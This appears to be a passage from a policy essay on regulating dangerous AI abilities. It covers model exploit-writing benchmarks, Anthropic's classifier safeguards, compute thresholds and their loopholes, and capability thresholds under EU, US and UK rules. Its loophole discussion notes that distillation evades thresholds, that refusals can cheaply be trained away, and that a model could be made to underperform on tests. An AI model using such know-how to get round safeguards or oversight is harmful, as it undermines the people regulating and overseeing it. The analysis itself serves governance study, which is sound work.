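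Even people who break into computer systems may be doing legitimate work. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester may take every step an attacker would, up to the theft itself, and the only difference is the owner's permission. That permission is a fact outside the model. A user can claim to have it, truthfully or not, and the technical work is the same either way.

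### Finding flaws and exploiting them

If finding flaws and exploiting them were wholly separate skills, a developer could in principle build a model that can find flaws, which is the skill defenders need most, but can't exploit them. Several tests from 2026 provide evidence on whether the two skills are separate.

Anthropic's Firefox test comes close to isolating the ability to exploit flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws in Firefox 147. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them in the next version. Testers gave each model 50 groups of crashes from the old version and ran five trials for each group, 250 in all, in a simplified setting without some of the browser's defences. The model had to choose a promising flaw and use it to copy a secret file, which ordinary code from a web page cannot do. Opus 4.6 had managed only two exploits in several hundred earlier attempts, though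 it had found the flaws itself. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more trials.

Nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than before. Anthropic's explanation, after inspecting a few transcripts, was that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the two best flaws but couldn't exploit them, so it wasted effort on them. If that is right, this model had the judgment to pick the best target without the skill to use it, though a few transcripts are weak evidence.

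*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two harder tests built by outside researchers. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Each model receives the flawed version and the patch that fixes it, and a program checks for 16 signs of progress towards full control. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached full control of the engine with 21 of the 41. No other model did so with any of them under the same conditions, though one managed two with its own custom software. ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 flaws. It sets a two-hour limit, and its basic version switches off some security protections. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

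The gap between the same two models was much narrower on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a general description. Anthropic reports scores of 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6 over 1,507 tasks. That is an improvement of about a quarter, compared with about tenfold for exploiting flaws in ExploitGym. Part of the contrast may come from the tests themselves, because CyberGym scores are already close to the maximum, which leaves a better model little room to show its advantage.

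*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reaches a similar result from broader evidence. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

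Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart, so it looked at real discoveries. After Mythos Preview arrived, the number of serious flaws recorded by twenty-one notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use of its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

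Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A start-up called AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is good at exploiting flaws, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

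So models can have the two abilities in very different proportions, but that doesn't mean a developer can choose the proportions. An exploit usually takes more steps than a bug report, and every step has to work, so the same general skill could produce a good score for finding bugs and almost nothing for exploiting them, as in the arithmetic above. On this reading, Opus 4.6 was somewhat less reliable at each step, rather than missing a separate ability to exploit bugs, and general training would eventually have fixed that whether or not anyone wanted the exploits.

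Mythos Preview also had a gap between finding and exploiting flaws, but on harder targets. It found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits for users who already had an account on the machine. The gap therefore depends on the target's defences as well as on the model, and a test on weakly defended software can make a model look more dangerous than it would be against better-defended software.

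### Sorting requests instead of abilities

Since Anthropic could not separate the abilities inside the model, it sorted the things people ask the model to do. Its system card for Mythos Preview lists three categories that the company's monitoring software looks for:

- Prohibited use, where Anthropic expects harmless requests to be very rare. Its example is developing computer worms, which spread by themselves.
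- High-risk dual use, where some requests are harmless but an attacker could do significant damage. Exploit development belongs here.
- Dual use, where harmless requests are frequent but harm is possible. Finding flaws belongs here.

The categories are defined by how many honest people make a request and how much damage a dishonest person could do with the answer. In terms of the five criteria, Anthropic was ranking requests by specificity. It let vetted Glasswing participants make all three kinds of request without automatic blocking. For models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual uses.

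For Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, Anthropic sorted security uses into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It accepts that all security abilities are dual-use to some extent, and that defenders regularly perform some of the prohibited actions, such as testing whether an intruder could get past their alarms. It prohibits these actions even for defenders because attackers gain far more from them. In the high-risk dual-use category, Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. It chose to block these requests until it had better ways to identify known good users.

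Anthropic now counted a search for a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could already find that flaw, and as high-risk if they could not. This is a sensible way to estimate how much an attacker gains, but the same search can go from high-risk to low-risk as other models and tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model tricked into finding it just before then would have given an attacker a severe vulnerability to exploit. The same answer today would give an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

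The line between allowed and blocked requests had already shifted by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the new model lets users at every level of access search source code for flaws, while it still blocks other risky requests. For professionals, the basic tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, covers assessing and validating flaws, but developing exploits requires the next tier up.

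These rules about requests let Anthropic sell one model as two products. Anthropic describes Fable 5, which was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small group of vetted users, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they detect one, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions the same way.

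The safeguards make a large difference to users. In Anthropic's tests of hacking tasks, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked requests, although the testers did not try to evade them. Outside the restricted fields, the products perform almost equally well. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research.

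The weights alone therefore don't determine what a user can do. An inspector could not tell from the weights whether they belonged to the public product or the restricted one, and a thief who copied them would not get Fable's classifiers.

### How much separation the evidence supports

The tests do not separate useful from harmful flaw-finding clearly enough to base a rule on. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, so a model that could not find flaws would be of little use for making software secure.

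A company can have its model refuse requests for ransomware and worms with little effect on honest customers, since hardly any of them ask for such programs. But it can't remove the underlying skills without making the model worse at legitimate work. Ransomware, for example, locks its victims' files by encrypting them, and encryption is ordinary programming that also protects bank transfers and medical records.

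Exploit development is the best candidate for a harmful ability that a developer might leave out, because some models could, briefly, find serious flaws but hardly ever exploit them. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and it announced Mythos Preview a month later. By November its model for everyday work, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.6% on simulated end-to-end attacks with its safeguards off, higher than the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September. A rule that relied on general models being poor at exploitation would have been out of date within weeks. None of these tests includes a model that programs as well as Mythos Preview but cannot write exploits.

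## Defining the target by computing power

Anthropic did not set out to make Mythos Preview good at hacking, and a government that regulates AI skill by skill has to guess which skill will appear next. It can avoid guessing by regulating computing power instead. Under a compute threshold, legal duties begin when the amount of calculation that went into a model, a rough sign of what the model can do, exceeds a set level. The European Union (EU), California and New York have put such thresholds into law. The US federal government had two until Donald Trump's administration withdrew them in 2025.

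### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

*C* = 6*ND*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (also called weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those *N* counts only the weights in use.

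Take Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

*C* = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have preferred.

An outsider who does not know a model's size can instead estimate its training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, a chip Nvidia sold for AI training, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 would have taken 20,000 A100s ten weeks, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the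 European Commission's research centre, want developers to report estimates from both methods, since a large gap between them may indicate a false report.

Experts disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler counted only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the computation and companies repeat it many times for one model. A year later Heim, writing with Erben, proposed counting all computation that directly changes the weights of the released model, with specific exceptions. Developers had meanwhile begun to put much more work into the later stages of training. According to the 2025 study, its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

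### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law or rule | Threshold in operations | Duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guidelines | 10²³, for models that generate language, images or video | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
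| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI diffusion rule | 10²⁶ | Get a licence to send unpublished weights abroad, with exceptions for close allies | Withdrawn in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
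| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's lower threshold only helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, 10²³ operations is typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk", a risk of serious effects across the EU market. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

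In 2026, an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk applications, but enforcement of the rules that already applied began on 2 August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

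President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about large training runs before and during the work. Companies did not have to test their models for dangerous abilities, but they had to share the results of any such tests, and Heim and Koessler thought a company with nothing to share would look irresponsible. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of genes and proteins. By July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above the higher threshold, but outside analysts estimated that one biology model had exceeded the lower one.

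The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to containment in Suleyman's sense, because it tried to control where finished models could go. It required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights, so a company needed no licence to release a model to the whole world.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts that Newsom asked whether a law should go by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. A year later he signed a milder law that also starts at 10²⁶ operations but counts later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical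 incidents, and New York will give them 72 hours. Neither state limits the size of the models anyone can train.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive, so regulators need a cheap way to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for this. Their main evidence is the scaling laws, patterns found by training models of many sizes. As compute grows, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks.

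Compute also has practical advantages. A developer planning a training run knows roughly how many operations it will take, so it can notify regulators before the model exists. A cloud company can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer could escape regulation based on a particular test by making its model do badly on that test, but cutting training compute while using the same methods would produce a worse model. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

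Heim and Koessler treat compute as only a rough proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to trigger reporting and testing, with each model's safeguards based on its test results. They point out that EU law on online platforms works similarly. A platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess its risks, although its user count gives little information about what those risks are.

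The article in Transformer also challenges critics who would stop counting compute and measure dangerous abilities directly. Every new model would then need expensive tests, including thousands that plainly pose no such danger, and the cost would burden start-ups most. This is a good argument for having some filter, but whether compute is a good enough one depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold.

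### What passes beneath the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, cites research in which better algorithms did as much for language models every nine months as a doubling of compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. Two years contain three halvings, so an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would then take

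10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵

A developer could build the model with an eighth of the compute that triggers California's law, and less than three months later could build it below the EU's threshold too. Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years. Combined with the eightfold saving in compute, that would cut the cost of the training run from $70 million to about $4.5 million in two years.

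More recent evidence hints at a faster rate. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. If compute fell as quickly, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ after two years. But compute may have fallen more slowly, because it also depends on the amount of training text (*C* = 6*ND*), and developers often train small models on more text. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

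The same confusion between size and compute weakens a popular argument against thresholds. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the language model developer Cohere, lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about four times as many tokens, so the difference in compute was only about fivefold. A fivefold difference can still move a model from one side of a threshold to the other.

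Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains are ordinary progress, which a regulator can follow by lowering the threshold, and that no developer can use less compute at a given moment without some loss. The law-journal article adds that the first developers to reach an ability give everyone else time to study it and prepare defences before it spreads. This warning is useful, but containment also requires some power over what happens afterwards. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so there may be little time to act on the warning.

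Distillation saves far more compute for whoever does it. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the large model uses 8.1 × 10²³ operations. Training the small one takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 4.8 × 10²². The EU law suggests counting both, and together they come to less than a tenth of its threshold. A regulator could bring the small model into scope only by adding the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large one.

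The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost was more than $5 million. The example above would cost roughly $600,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the bill would not have covered it. Erben and colleagues give rules for attributing compute in distillation and similar cases, but they expect each new definition to encourage designs that comply with its wording and defeat its purpose. A defender of thresholds can answer that distillation needs a strong model to copy from, and that whoever trained that model has already crossed the threshold. Regulating that developer helps little if the model is open-weight, because the developer can't control who copies from it.

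Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own use those duties. But training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule does not cover the modification that matters most for misuse.

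Models can also become more capable after training ends. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out a long series of reasoning steps before it answers, and it does better with more time. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B wrote a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, one fifty-millionth of its training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements, though they don't expect these to let a model skip several generations. By 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

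An article in Transformer replies that lawmakers can count more kinds of computation, including the computation used to produce answers, or extend the law to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The article calls this last option "a bit of a fudge". It would close most of the gaps, but officials would have to measure performance, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

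Small specialised models were never likely to reach these thresholds. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives as its main example the Ukrainian military, which uses models with only millions of parameters on small computers about a fourteenth as powerful as a leading Nvidia chip. Puri estimated the computing power that criminals and propagandists would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, basing the scale of each campaign on a real case. Ten V100s, older Nvidia chips that were not under export controls, would cover even the highest estimates and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models small enough to run on such hardware could carry out every campaign.

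Lowering the threshold to catch these uses would make things worse, because it would catch ordinary work first. Puri also measured the computing power used for ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training the systems that recommend products. Each of these tasks took more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns.

Defenders accept most of this. The article in Transformer says compute thresholds suit "anticipated" risks, those that the most advanced models may soon pose, and that sexual deepfakes and racial bias need other rules. Heim and Koessler likewise think most AI regulation should not depend on compute. Leaving other risks to other rules is reasonable for fraud, which the police already investigate, but harder to accept for biology, where a small model might contribute to a catastrophe. Order 14110's lower threshold was an attempt to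 deal with this, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so many laboratories could train one above any useful threshold. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there is little evidence that they follow scaling laws.

### How many models cross each line

Thresholds that miss some dangerous models may also cover far too many harmless ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the industry's total computing use would grow about fourfold a year, and divided that total among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

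| Threshold | Released models, April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These figures include models that companies may never offer in Europe or America and leave out modified versions of existing models, so they do not show how many models each law will cover. The trend is still clear, and it is very different from what Europe had planned for. According to *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

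In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months. It also reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and national governments had urged it to. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review.

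Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, so that it captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Kumar and Manning find that a moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far, it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year until 2028.

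A regulator who sets a compute threshold to track the most advanced models can no longer track a particular ability. Suppose again that the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, while the largest training runs grow four- or fivefold a year. After two years, the regulator would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 8 to keep catching the same ability, or raise it by a factor of 16 to 25 to keep catching only the leaders. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of at least 128. Raising the threshold makes sense if the regulator wants to learn what is coming, but not if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of most people's hands, because each generation of models would escape scrutiny just as it became cheap enough for anyone to build.

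### Whether the number has replaced the purpose

Gupta and Reddie argue that American officials never defined the "weaponization" of AI they were trying to prevent, so that "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective". This objection would hold even if compute tracked ability perfectly. Once the argument was about chips and operation counts, they say, companies with a financial stake could turn it into a trade negotiation. Gupta and Reddie would instead start by defining weaponisation in terms of intent and demonstrated capability.

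Their main example is the diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Under the rule, close allies would get American chips easily, adversaries would get none, and other countries would get quotas of computing power. Four months later the department announced it would withdraw the rule because of the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. The announcement did not address the misuse the rule was meant to prevent. In December 2025 the Trump administration went further and approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

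The charge fits this history only in part. Kumar and Manning describe the rule as meant from the start to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, so commercial advantage was not a later addition. The new president had also revoked Order 14110 on taking office, along with many other orders of the previous administration, and would probably have dropped a diffusion rule built on any other definition. The EU's threshold, which is the same kind of number, survived and is now backed by fines. Repealing the EU's law would take a vote of its legislature, whereas a president can revoke an order with a signature. Legal form and a change of government explain the end of the diffusion rule at least as well as a badly chosen proxy does.

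Gupta and Reddie argue more convincingly that a purely numerical threshold is easy to change, because nobody has to produce evidence about harm to change it. The European debate supports this, even though nobody there was selling chips to China. Erben and colleagues say that the older models above 10²⁵ probably pose no systemic risk, but they also want a threshold that yields as many models as officials have the capacity to evaluate. Matching the threshold to that capacity is sensible administration, but it has little to do with how much computation makes a model dangerous.

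The US government has abandoned the computing threshold, but its purpose has not become clearer. Dodge and Hochberg could not tell what its June 2026 export order to Anthropic covered. Under the diffusion rule, the company could at least have checked its own operation count against the threshold.

### Earlier limits on computer speed and encryption

The United States had tried numerical limits on general-purpose technology before. During the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, which could help to design nuclear weapons and break codes, and measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia. Officials kept raising the limit as ordinary computers got faster, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 figure. Apple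 used the rules in a 1999 advertisement that showed its new desktop computer surrounded by tanks. Buyers could also link several permitted machines into one that exceeded the limit. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, judged the system ineffective.

Export controls on encryption had a much better number to use, the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so its length largely determines how long a spy agency needs to try them all, which was what the American government cared about. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export most products only with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke such a key in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. The government began to allow 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible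 values, and in 1998 a campaign group built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke one in under three days. By then programmers abroad were offering strong encryption, and online shops and banks everywhere needed it. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

The computer limit failed because its number went out of date. The encryption limit measured the right thing, but it failed because anyone could copy the software. AI has both problems, since training-compute thresholds go out of date as MTOPS limits did, and finished weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. The encryption limits also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, which let attackers read supposedly secure traffic. An outdated compute threshold does less harm than that in Europe or California, where companies over the threshold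 must run tests and file paperwork but don't lose a sale.

### Compute against the five criteria

Compute does best on observability, because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before training starts. Checking a developer's figure is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the EU and the United States both relied on companies' own reports, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. According to the article in Transformer, secret training is very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then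 lie to a government that might well find out. This argument is persuasive for a commercial developer in a country that enforces such a law, but much less so for a government's own laboratory.

Few organisations can pay for the largest training runs of any given year. This scarcity does not last for any fixed level of ability, because the price of a fixed number of operations falls steadily and the number of operations needed to reach that level falls faster.

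Whether causing harm requires a great deal of compute depends on who is trying to do it. The developer of the first model with a new ability has to use that much, so a compute threshold will usually cover them. People who later misuse the ability can download the weights, distil the model or train their own with a better algorithm, and small specialised models don't need that much compute.

A computing threshold can quickly become outdated. Within about two years, 10²⁵ operations went from marking the world's most advanced models to a level that dozens of models had passed. Regulators can update the figure, but to know whether to raise or lower it, they first have to decide whether it should identify the most advanced models or models with a given ability.

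A computing threshold is weakest on specificity. Nearly all uses of models above the threshold are harmless, and the number of operations used in training does not indicate which abilities a model gained. Order 14110 had to include a description of the training data to single out biology models, because they could not be identified by the number of operations alone.

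## Defining the target by measured capability

A government might learn whether a model could break into a power company's network by testing the model, but not by counting the operations used to train it. Under a capability threshold, extra safeguards or legal duties begin when tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In June 2026 the US government began a voluntary version that covers hacking ability.

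### From a harm to a line

People who write capability thresholds start with a harm, such as an attack that blacks out a country. They then work out what a model would need to be able to do to make that harm much more likely, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended control systems without expert help. Testers can't try this on a real grid, so they build substitutes, such as simulated networks and collections of flawed software. The threshold's writers then choose which test result counts as reaching it and set out what the developer must do when a model gets that result.

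For biological weapons, testers often measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's abilities compared with other available tools. They might ask two groups of science graduates to plan a dangerous experiment, one using a search engine and the other using the model, and have experts mark the plans. If the search engine group averages 20% and the model group averages 50%, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

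The leading developers have drawn their lines in different places.

| Framework | Line for hacking | Line for biological and chemical weapons | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025), "High" | Removes bottlenecks on large-scale attacks, for example by automating operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Apply safeguards before release |
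| OpenAI (April 2025), "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one by itself with laboratory equipment | Apply safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential, with a higher line for new weapons | Keep up filters, access controls and security |
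| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Make and review a case that the risk is acceptable |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the two thresholds differ mainly in when the duties start. A "High" model needs no special protection while it stays inside the company, but a "Critical" one needs safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists commitments on weapons, sabotage by the model itself and automated research, but none on hacking. The omission is surprising because Anthropic built Mythos Preview, which it restricted even without such a commitment.

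Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe" leave a lot to the company's judgment. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Companies have dealt with this partly by reversing the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. This approach is cautious, but it leads to more over-inclusion as models improve and companies can rule out less.

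Uplift also depends on which tools the comparison group has. If someone publishes an open-weight model that raises the first group of graduates from 20% to 45%, the original model's uplift falls from 30 points to 5, although the model has not changed. Six successive models could each add 5 points, 30 in total, without any of them crossing a threshold of 20. OpenAI avoided this in its "High" biological threshold by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the tools of 2021. Over time, though, this comparison will include help that anyone can download in the uplift it measures. A fixed baseline measures the total rise in danger. A moving baseline is more useful to a company deciding whether to release a particular model, because it measures what withholding that model would achieve.

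The policies keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### Executive Order 14409

Donald Trump brought capability thresholds into federal policy on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The threshold in Order 14110 had been based on a number of computing operations. The new order gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of hacking tests and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination.

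A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) told legislators that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It added that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

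The criteria stayed secret. Officials went through the draft framework with AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but the administration had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

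It is reasonable to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass or fail a published test, and a good set of hacking problems might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publicly describe the level of ability that worries it, as OpenAI does. Without that description, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold covers too many models, and a small company cannot predict whether its next model will cross it.

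Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. Someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models appeared to be outside the framework.

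The order itself makes no such exception. If Nolan's unnamed sources are right, the officials who wrote the framework left out open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because published weights cannot be recalled. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached Chinese developers, but it could have reached American ones. Some people in the industry told Nolan that exclusion might hurt American developers of open-weight models, since customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

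The government has also acted without a published threshold. Its June export order to Anthropic, as Forlini recounts, effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had worked with officials on security. Because the government can issue such orders, companies have good reason to cooperate with the voluntary framework.

### Three rounds of tests in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes much more about what it measures. Some of its tests are single problems in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level problems, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year earlier, no model had solved any of them.

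Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through alone. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route to complete control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

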